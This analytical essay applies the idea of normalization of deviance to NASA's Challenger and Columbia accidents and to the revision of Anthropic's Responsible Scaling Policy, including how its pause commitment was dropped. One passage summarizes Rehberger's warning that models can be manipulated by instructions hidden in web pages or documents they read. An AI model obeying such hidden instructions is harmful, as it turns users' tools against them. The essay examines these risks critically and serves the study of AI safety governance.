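**Structural secrecy** is the loss of information as it passes through an organization, even when nobody hides it. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued over thick packs of charts for a day, but the top level might spend ten minutes on two pages. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature shrank to a single chart that left it out. Safety officials could not easily correct this because they relied on the same engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

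Vaughan found the same mechanisms in the teleconference. Participants expected arguments to be backed by numbers, and they respected the chain of command. Boisjoly testified that he left feeling defeated, but also that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer out.

Her claim that no rules were violated goes a little too far, and it is safer to say that staff mostly followed them. The Presidential Commission found that managers had not reported launch constraints to the level above Marshall, as NASA's procedures required. In December 1985 Thiokol also asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system while engineers were still working on it. The Thiokol manager who drafted the request explained, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error. None of this proves that anyone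 gambled with the crew's lives, and the waivers at the centre of the original accusation seem to have followed procedure.

### Columbia and the question of recurrence

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam may have come loose on every flight, and engineers came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. They called such events "in-family", meaning within past experience. The investigators compared that experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger problem.

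In October 2002 an unusually large piece of foam hit part of a booster. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier losses from the same part of the tank, and they postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. The investigators found no series of increasingly worried memos like those Thiokol's engineers had written.

In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both accidents, Vaughan argues that the many changes NASA made after Challenger dealt mainly with individuals and procedures. NASA moved or retired the managers involved, tracked problems more carefully and set up a new safety office. But the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and budget pressure returned.

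The 2003 findings are not an independent test of Vaughan's theory because, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The facts about the foam are better evidence, since they do not depend on her reading of Challenger. Vaughan also made a real, though general, prediction in her 1996 book when she warned that NASA was again under the economic strain that preceded the first disaster.

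### Hindsight, responsibility and loose use

Because we know both stories end in accidents, we can easily see a slide towards disaster in decisions that looked sound at the time. NASA accepted anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, and most of these never destroyed a shuttle. If researchers study only the accepted risks that ended in an accident, they cannot tell how often acceptance is a mistake. Vaughan replies that she reconstructed the decisions in order, using what people knew at each point, and that hindsight misled the Presidential Commission more. The commission took testimony from the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch but from none of those who favoured it. Her reply answers the charge that she misread the decisions, but two accidents at one agency cannot establish how often organizations accept anomalies without harm.

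When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought the launch, and her theory seemed to leave little room for his choice or that of the managers who overruled him. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board insisted that individuals remain responsible for their actions, but argued that replacing them would not solve NASA's problems. We can understand why a decision seemed normal without excusing it, and four Thiokol managers could have kept to their engineers' advice.

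The term has also become looser as it has spread. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book for patient safety workers, attributes the accident partly to a "tendency toward secrecy" and to a culture that played down or dismissed unwelcome test results. In Vaughan's account, engineers took the results seriously, and information faded without anyone concealing it. Vaughan herself contributes to this looseness by suggesting that the concept might also explain how social workers come to overlook abuse in foster families, and even how Victorian attitudes to sex gave way to modern ones. A concept that covers every gradual change explains little, so the term is more useful when limited to cases with her original elements: a stated standard, a departure that insiders examined and accepted, and later decisions that relied on that acceptance.

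### Rehberger's warning about AI products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay on Embrace The Red, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The essay concerns companies that build products on large language models and let the models' outputs trigger real actions, such as running code. These outputs are not fully reliable, and an attacker can manipulate them by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. In a passage quoted in Willison's (2025) blog post of the same title, Rehberger argues that companies relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

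NASA also treated safe returns as evidence that a known flaw was under control. The AI case is worse in one respect, because attackers look for weaknesses and adapt, so a year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried hard yet.

Rehberger, however, describes an industry from the outside, without the kind of internal records Vaughan had for a single programme. Many AI products have no written standard as definite as NASA's fail-safe rule, so it is hard to say what they are deviating from. We also seldom know what the staff believed. If a company understands the risk of prompt injection and ships anyway to beat a rival, it is taking a calculated gamble, which is the explanation Vaughan rejected for Challenger. Willison blurs the difference between such a gamble and the process Vaughan described by defining deviance as "ignoring safety protocols". Rehberger's essay is a reasonable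 warning about a habit of mind, but it does not show that Vaughan's process has occurred at any particular company.

### What the idea predicts for a safety policy

Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires "thorough" testing for dangerous capabilities before each release, and this initially takes four weeks. One model differs only slightly from the last, so staff reuse some earlier results and finish in three. The decision is sensible, and nothing bad follows. They plan on three weeks for the next model and find a good reason to drop another test. A year later they are testing for five days, and everyone involved can honestly say they never decided to abandon the standard.

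If a company is normalizing exceptions, its internal records should contain a technical justification for each one, and later justifications should cite earlier exceptions as precedents. The summaries that reach executives should be shorter and more confident than what the testers wrote. Staff who object should find that they have to prove a model is dangerous, although under the framework the company is supposed to show that it is safe. Some of the objectors may have approved earlier exceptions themselves. Shortened safety testing, which journalists have reported at OpenAI, would fit this pattern only if earlier cuts had been used to justify later ones. A single large cut, ordered by an executive over the testers' objections, would suggest competition or disregard for the policy instead.

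The process could go further at an AI company than it did at NASA because the evidence is poorer. NASA recovered the boosters after most flights, and engineers could measure the damage. A near miss with a released model may leave no comparable evidence, and if the feared event is rare, such as a biological attack, years without one are only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

Openly rewriting a policy differs from normalization because outsiders can see the change. In normalization, the text stays the same but people come to read it differently, so staff can sincerely report that they are complying. Anthropic's published revisions are therefore not in themselves examples of normalization. But revisions can be connected to it if a company changes its policy to match exceptions that have already become routine, or makes a series of small revisions and judges each one only against the version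 before it. Checking for this would require comparing the latest version with the first, and each revision with what staff were doing before it.

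## Why Anthropic's staff wrote a pause commitment in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, contained an unusually plain commitment to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards were ready. Some of the people who designed and defended the policy took this to mean that Anthropic would stop, while others saw it mainly as preparation for laws that would make every company stop. This disagreement had no practical effect in 2023 because Anthropic's models were still below the level at which a pause might be needed.

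### What the first policy promised

Anthropic based the policy on an idea from METR, then called ARC Evals, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

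| Level | Models it covered | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; included Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic attackers; usage rules; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
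| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic wrote in bold type that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe. It also promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always have rules for the next level.

Under the pause commitment, staff would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the level at which the model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided the warning at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before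 the next and still be below that level.

If a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, staff would write better tests, and the board would approve an updated policy before training resumed. Otherwise training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

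Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. This level of detail is some evidence of good faith, since a company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to specify what should happen to a half-trained model. The evidence is limited, though, because writing a procedure takes little effort.

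The policy had a narrow emergency exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. A commercial rival moving ahead would not obviously count as such an emergency. Under a footnote, staff could not treat other companies' models as part of the existing level of risk, because a dangerous model elsewhere would not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

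In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That description fits the escape clause in later versions, but the 2023 exception was much narrower.

The board could still amend the policy, though Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) called the commitments "our current best guess" and said that course corrections would almost certainly be necessary. Readers therefore had good reason to expect new tests and thresholds, but much less reason to expect that Anthropic would remove the pause commitment, as it did in 2026.

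### The goals its designers stated

A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In the 2026 essay, Karnofsky described his own goals, and his account largely agrees with METR's.

One goal was to create urgency inside companies. If a company's policy is that a model is unsafe to train without strong security, people who want to train the model have to get that security built. Anthropic made the same argument in its announcement: the threat of a pause gave it a direct incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". Karnofsky says this did not require an ironclad commitment, because a company would be embarrassed enough to miss a standard it had publicly associated with safety.

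The designers also wanted companies to try out practices that the law could later adopt. Nobody knew which tests to run, how often to run them, or which safeguards each result should require, and companies could experiment faster than legislatures. METR hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months, that outsiders would compare and criticize them, and that regulators could then hire people with practical experience. Karnofsky thought that governments would treat the companies' practices as a minimum if they became serious about AI risk, and that otherwise voluntary practices might be the best available.

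This hope was more reasonable in 2023 than it looks now. As Karnofsky points out in his essay, prospects for strong regulation were then near their peak. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had recently begun warning the public about catastrophic risks, and a British summit on AI safety and a US executive order on AI were weeks away.

The remaining goal was agreement about the risk. METR wanted if-then commitments to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, so that the argument would depend on test results instead of predictions. METR admitted that the science of these tests was very new, and that the tests might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

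Karnofsky lists a substantial voluntary pause not backed by regulation as "not a core goal". He thought a few developers might slow down somewhat if they were far ahead of everyone else, but he did not rely on it. He wrote this while defending the decision to drop the pause commitment, so what the designers wrote in 2023 is better evidence of their intentions.

METR's 2023 post supports him in part. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it recommended an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. A company could use the clause only after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. But METR told readers to expect a halt in AI development if good tests found dangerous capabilities, and suggested that a policy might commit a company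 to pause indefinitely for the most extreme ones. A reader could reasonably conclude that a pause was a large part of the point.

Karnofsky's account is also limited because he did not work at Anthropic when it adopted the policy, and because the company did not copy METR's broad escape clause. His goals help explain why the idea existed, but they don't establish what Anthropic's own staff thought they were promising.

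### Hubinger's defence and its critics

The fullest account by someone involved in the drafting is *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research scientist. He was answering campaigners who wanted an immediate pause in AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it. A responsible scaling policy puts that condition in writing, which gives companies and governments something definite to adopt.

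Hubinger then described how this might lead to safety. Companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would turn the promises into binding rules. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to understand the inner workings of models well enough to show that a very capable one was safe. A company that could not show this would have to stop scaling until it could. Even this defence of the policy as a pause therefore depended on legislation. Hubinger presented the sequence as one way things could go well, not as a forecast, and warned that any step could fail.

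In the comments, Joe Collman warned that safety advocates might accept a policy because they thought it implied a later pause, but that companies would interpret it differently when the time came and continue with government approval. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said he was writing partly to encourage public scrutiny that might prevent it. Another commenter complained that companies could already abandon their promises if they feared losing to a less careful competitor. This complaint fit METR's suggested clause better than Anthropic's exception, but it anticipated the argument Anthropic later made.

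Other critics feared that the policies would get in the way of stronger measures. METR's original post, still available on LessWrong as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, presented the idea as "a pragmatic middle ground", which made a moratorium sound extreme. *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, another LessWrong post, quotes James Payor's objection that the name presumes companies can scale responsibly and have no reason to stop.

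Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, went further in an essay with a co-author who signed as Gabe. They argued that companies were using these policies to "safety-wash" their work, and accused many AI safety advocates of endorsing the policies loudly while privately believing that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. Their criticism resembles Brunsson's worry that a strong statement can satisfy the people who were demanding action.

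One reader replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if it is more likely to pass. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, provided that campaigners do not hide their first preference, but it does not address the charge that the compromise made something better less likely.

METR edited its post on 26 October 2023 to replace the phrase about a middle ground. In an added note, METR explained that readers had worried the wording would make these policies seem like a good substitute for regulation or for a reliable global pause.

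We cannot know what governments would have done if nobody had proposed responsible scaling policies. California, New York and the European Union later required safety frameworks, which supports the designers' theory that voluntary practice can become law. But Karnofsky says no government has come close to requiring companies to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues in the discussion of Karnofsky's essay that the effort spent on conditional promises was therefore a huge waste. Karnofsky replies that if governments were so unwilling to slow AI when it becomes dangerous, campaigns to pause it immediately had even less chance of success.

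### What staff told outsiders

Habryka is also the commenter who remembers Anthropic staff saying that the policy bound the company to the mast. He says they contrasted it with vaguer promises Anthropic might have made not to advance the state of the art, and told him to hold the company to the policy's thresholds. Some said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought such protection was impossible and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says nearly every employee he spoke to dismissed the prediction.

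Most of this rests on memory, but Habryka also quotes a written exchange from 2023. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence in bold type and called the criticism lazy.

In 2026 Hubinger replied that Habryka had misunderstood the exchange. Hubinger said he had been defending the clarity of the text, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. He also said that his case for these policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he thought people should place less hope in the policies.

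Habryka compares this to a website that tells a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The first statement was accurate, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Hubinger is right about what the 2023 text said, and his original post does make regulation an essential step. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and a reader of Hubinger's answer would have been more confident than the amendment procedure justified.

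Karnofsky replies that he always expected these policies to reduce risk mainly through government action, and that he usually mentioned escape clauses too. Habryka largely accepts this. He says Karnofsky was clear and consistent with him, but other staff were not. He does not recall any of them saying the policy applied only if other companies adopted something similar.

Anthropic's official language was closer to what Habryka remembers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the company repeated that description in 2025. Outsiders who believed Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did were relying on the company's own description.

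Even so, Habryka does not think Anthropic should have kept the promise regardless of the consequences. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it. The disagreement is therefore more about whether Anthropic's staff should have known the company wouldn't pause than about whether it should have paused.

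### A promise that is best only when made

In his 2023 post, Hubinger listed as an advantage that the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, because companies and governments give up possible future gains much more willingly than gains they already have. This makes a promise easier to obtain but harder to keep, since the future gains eventually become present ones.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the planner's best option when announced but not when the time comes to carry it out. To see how this could happen to a sincere pause commitment, suppose a company has promised to pause if its model becomes dangerous. The totals below use invented numbers to compare keeping the promise with breaking it.

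| | The company pauses alone | Regulation binds every company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing | −10 | −1 |
| Gain in safety | +2 | +15 |
| Reputational loss avoided | +3 | +3 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **+17** |

A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the world becomes only slightly safer because the rivals carry on. Regulation that binds every company greatly reduces the danger, and no company loses much to its rivals.

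For a drafter in 2023 who thinks binding regulation has a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, the expected value of keeping the promise is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × (−5) = 8.2. The drafter can therefore make the promise sincerely, intending the company to pause even if it has to do so alone. The expected value is positive at any probability above about 23 percent, so the drafter does not need to be very optimistic about regulation.

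Avoiding the reputational loss arguably should not count as a reason to make the promise, since the loss exists only because of the promise. Without that item, the expected value is still 5.2. A better objection is that regulation would make the company pause whether or not it had promised to. The large gain in the right-hand column therefore counts in favor of the promise only if the promise makes regulation more likely, as METR and Hubinger hoped it would.

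Suppose the dangerous model arrives before the regulation does. The drafter's 60 percent no longer matters, and the company has to choose between pausing alone, worth −5, and breaking or rewriting its promise, worth 0. It will drop the promise unless the reputational loss exceeds 8, the cost of pausing minus the gain in safety. This can happen even if nobody lied and the executives care about safety as much as they did before.

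With the same numbers, embarrassment can work for some commitments but not others. A possible reputational loss of 3 is enough to make a company build a safeguard that costs 2, but not enough to make it accept a pause that costs 10. Karnofsky's goal of creating urgency could therefore succeed even if the pause behind it was never likely to happen.

The example shows that a sincere drafter could have made the promise, not that Anthropic's drafters were sincere. A cynic who planned to break the promise if regulation failed would expect 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 0 = 10.2, which is better still. Since both might write the same sentence, we would need to know what they said privately or what they did to prepare for a pause to tell them apart.

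A careful drafter could foresee the problem and promise to pause only if rivals did too. But that promise would put less pressure on the company's own staff and give a hesitant government less to build on. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay, stressing that this was speculation, suggested that Karnofsky might have wanted the policy to promise a pause regardless of rivals because the stronger wording would produce better results, without believing that Anthropic should pause alone. If anyone who worked on the policy did think this way, they sincerely wanted to reduce risk but did not mean the promise as written.

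### Shared wording and separate authority

People can also sign the same text because they understand it differently. The pause commitment was clear enough, but the policy left open how long it would last and what it was for. Karnofsky notes that people explain Anthropic's later change to the policy differently because they understood its goals differently when the company adopted it. An employee who wanted Anthropic to stop at a dangerous capability and one who wanted a model for legislation could both support the 2023 version without discovering that they disagreed.

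Some of the gaps were deliberate. Hubinger recommended early policies "with explicit holes in them", because small successes would build support for stronger rules later, and the blank entry for ASL-4 was one such hole. Other gaps seem to have been accidental. Karnofsky reports that some people thought ASL-3 security was supposed to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. Vague wording makes agreement easier at first, but it postpones the argument until someone has to commit resources to one reading or the other.

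Karnofsky was also more willing to support ambitious requirements because he expected the policy to change, and he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would object to anything unrealistic. This was reasonable for an outside adviser, but it left the companies to check whether the requirements were realistic. Habryka says the Anthropic staff he met were confident that they could meet even the hardest security goals.

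Finally, as with the share buybacks, the people who shaped the promise were not the ones who would have to give up money to keep it. METR and Christiano were outside the company, and Hubinger was a research scientist. Later decisions about whether to keep the promise belonged mainly to the board and senior executives.

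## How Anthropic revised its policy and dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic published eight new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between October 2024 and July 2026. The first three kept the pause commitment but made it easier to avoid, and the fourth, Version 3.0, dropped it. The company published every version with a changelog, so outsiders can usually see what changed and when. They have a much harder time telling whether Anthropic made a change because it had learned something or because a requirement was about to become inconvenient.

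### October 2024: late tests and a wider escape clause

Version 2.0 gave staff more discretion. The 2023 policy had specified tests in advance, but staff could now choose their tests and had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic replaced the sixfold safety margin with informal forecasts because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also described the ASL-3 safeguards by what they should achieve instead of listing each measure.

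With the new version, Anthropic published a review of its first year that admitted four departures from the original text.

| Departure from the 2023 policy | Anthropic's remedy |
|---|---|
| Staff finished the latest round of tests three days late | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the policy's autonomy tests without amending the policy, which its wording arguably required | Clarified the wording |
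| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| Staff did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin | Dropped the margin |

None of these lapses looks serious, and Anthropic's disclosure of even a three-day delay suggests it was not trying to hide them. It also had a sensible reason to lengthen the interval, because the old deadline had made teams test often instead of testing well. But in three of the four cases, it changed the rule so that the same conduct would comply next time. Insiders had examined a departure, judged it harmless and adjusted the standard, much as Vaughan described at NASA. The revision therefore involved a trace of normalization, although Anthropic made it openly.

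The most important change was in a footnote. The 2023 policy had allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund compare this with the later, broader clause, which applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent protections. Progress by an ordinary commercial rival could therefore release Anthropic from its commitment to pause.

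The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists eleven "most notable changes" in Version 2.0 but omits the escape clause. In the opening sentence, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the changelog would have thought the commitment was as strong as before.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests to warn when a model was approaching it, before training any ASL-3 model. Version 2.0 of the policy made this promise unclear by redefining an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. Version 2.1 dropped the promise in March 2025. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and committed instead to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

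The change attracted little attention until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. That day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the company had released the model without meeting its earlier promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article to add this and acknowledge that a document linked from Anthropic's version history discussed the change. But Anthropic had also originally promised detailed warning tests, which the new policy lacked.

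Some critics had overstated the point. In an online discussion, someone from Anthropic called one version of the claim false, because the policy named two further thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and staff had tested Opus 4 against both. One participant apologized. Another said they had meant only that Anthropic's promise had changed since 2023, not that the company had dropped ASL-4. Anthropic's side had also made a mistake, since crossing AI R&D-4 triggered only ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders had little chance of holding the company to a policy that even people who worked with it could misread.

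The narrower complaint still holds after these corrections. Anthropic had named thresholds above ASL-3 but had not worked out the safeguards they would require. The 2023 promise was meant to ensure that rules for the next level would always be ready, and a promise to reconsider the thresholds does not ensure that. Anthropic disclosed this revision, but readers had to find it in a changelog.

### May 2025: security against insiders

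Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people getting unguarded access to a model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through an employee stealing the weights. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had some sympathy with this argument as it applied to biological weapons. But the security standard also had to cover models that could automate a junior researcher's work, and rivals or governments might want to steal those for other reasons. Greenblatt also pointed out that the exclusion covered any employee with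 access to "systems that process model weights", and Anthropic did not say how many people that was. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a large exclusion could weaken protection against outsiders too.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard when it found that Opus 4 might need it. Innocent explanations were also possible, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old policy's wording but were too burdensome to maintain. Karnofsky's 2026 essay makes the suspicion more plausible. He writes that protecting against skilled insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, although staff disagreed about whether the policy required it.

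Anthropic removed a requirement that it probably could not have met, just before the requirement applied. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the company had simply been learning about the threat. More likely, preparing for ASL-3 forced staff to decide what the policy's text meant, and they chose a standard they could meet. Anthropic may still have been right about the threat, and none of this proves a breach.

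### February 2026: Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections. The old policy had also required more capable models to have security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, but the new one made this a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

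The new version still contained promises to delay development or release, but only in two situations. Both involved a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
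- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These conditions reversed the burden of proof. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a rival without equivalent safeguards. Under Version 3.0, it may continue unless it has good evidence about its rivals, and it admits in the same appendix that it will often lack such evidence. Williams and Freund describe the change as starting from a lower level of protection and raising it if others do, instead of starting high and lowering it if they don't.

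Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to produce two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify the danger. If its main argument for going ahead is that rivals create the danger anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards and other safety work, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

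Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. Tests had left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could not show whether the risk was low or high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

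Version 3.0 is therefore the clearest example of an open revision in the series. Anthropic rejected the option that could have let it do less while keeping the legitimacy of its old promise.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a new policy the following month. He argues that the old one had started to distort the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or the highest research threshold, AI R&D-5, the policy would in practice force it to stop or slow down. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

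Karnofsky also thought the targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a long pause. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. By contrast, protecting models against jailbreaks for ASL-3 had been ambitious but achievable, and it got many departments working on the same problem. In his analogy, someone running five kilometres will go faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

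Finally, he argued that pausing alone would achieve little. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after an expensive laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects the evidence to be similarly inconclusive at higher ASLs. He thinks a company that paused because of such evidence would look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He allows that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

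The difficulty of reaching the targets does not by itself justify dropping the pause, because the old policy prescribed a pause for exactly the case in which safeguards were not ready. It is a reason to drop the pause only if pausing is a bad idea. Anthropic's evidence is also weaker than it looks. In its announcement, Anthropic quoted a report from the research organization RAND that called "SL5" security "currently not possible", but the standard the company had moved to its industry recommendations was roughly SL4, one level lower.

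The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim that pausing alone would do little good. This is a forecast of how politicians and rivals would react to something no leading company has tried. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky's evidence about ambiguous tests is good, though, and it counts against a pause that starts automatically, but less against intermediate steps. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability, neither of which would have put Anthropic far behind its competitors.

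Karnofsky's account also contains the best evidence of decoupling in the history of the policy. He says preparations for ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 work because the goals were "daunting and abstract". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says many staff could read early discussions of something like Version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic reissued the policy in March and May of that year with the pause commitment still in it. For about a year, Anthropic publicly promised a pause that the person leading the revision thought unwise, while staff were not preparing very hard for the safeguards that would have made a pause unnecessary.

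This did not require deception. The higher requirements did not yet apply, and Karnofsky complains that the revision took far too long. People worked in good faith under a formal policy that no longer described what the organization was likely to do, a situation Meyer and Rowan would have recognized.

### The case against

The critics agree with some of Karnofsky's reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise to pause, and Habryka thinks dropping the promise was right. They object that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited from that reliance.

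Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic in the same collection, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider firm rules. Thomas partly agreed. He thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that many employees in 2023 and 2024, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in presenting it as much more ironclad than it was. He disputed that the promise had made regulation less likely, since its supporters had hoped to turn it into law.

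Thomas's admission matters because Thomas favours Version 3.0 and had little to gain by making it. It supports Habryka's recollection that staff oversold the policy, but it is equally consistent with an honest mistake and a sales pitch.

Mowshowitz also objects that the policy had force because people would be angry if Anthropic broke it, yet Karnofsky treats their anger as a reason to make fewer promises. Karnofsky would rather people judged each change on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is dishonourable. That would be reasonable if outsiders could judge the merits, but they usually can't, because Anthropic holds most of the evidence about its models and security. A presumption against loosening is a crude substitute for inspecting that evidence, but without it a company can always find a plausible reason to loosen its commitments.

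Habryka objects to calling the new promises commitments and suggests saying that Anthropic is "intending" to carry them out. Thomas replies that the company does follow whatever its current policy says. By that standard, Anthropic has a fair record so far under Version 3.0. It published its second Risk Report within six months of the first. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. It judged the system by comparing its results with those of outsiders paid to find jailbreaks. This supports Karnofsky's view that staff meet realistic goals, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged that it had met it.

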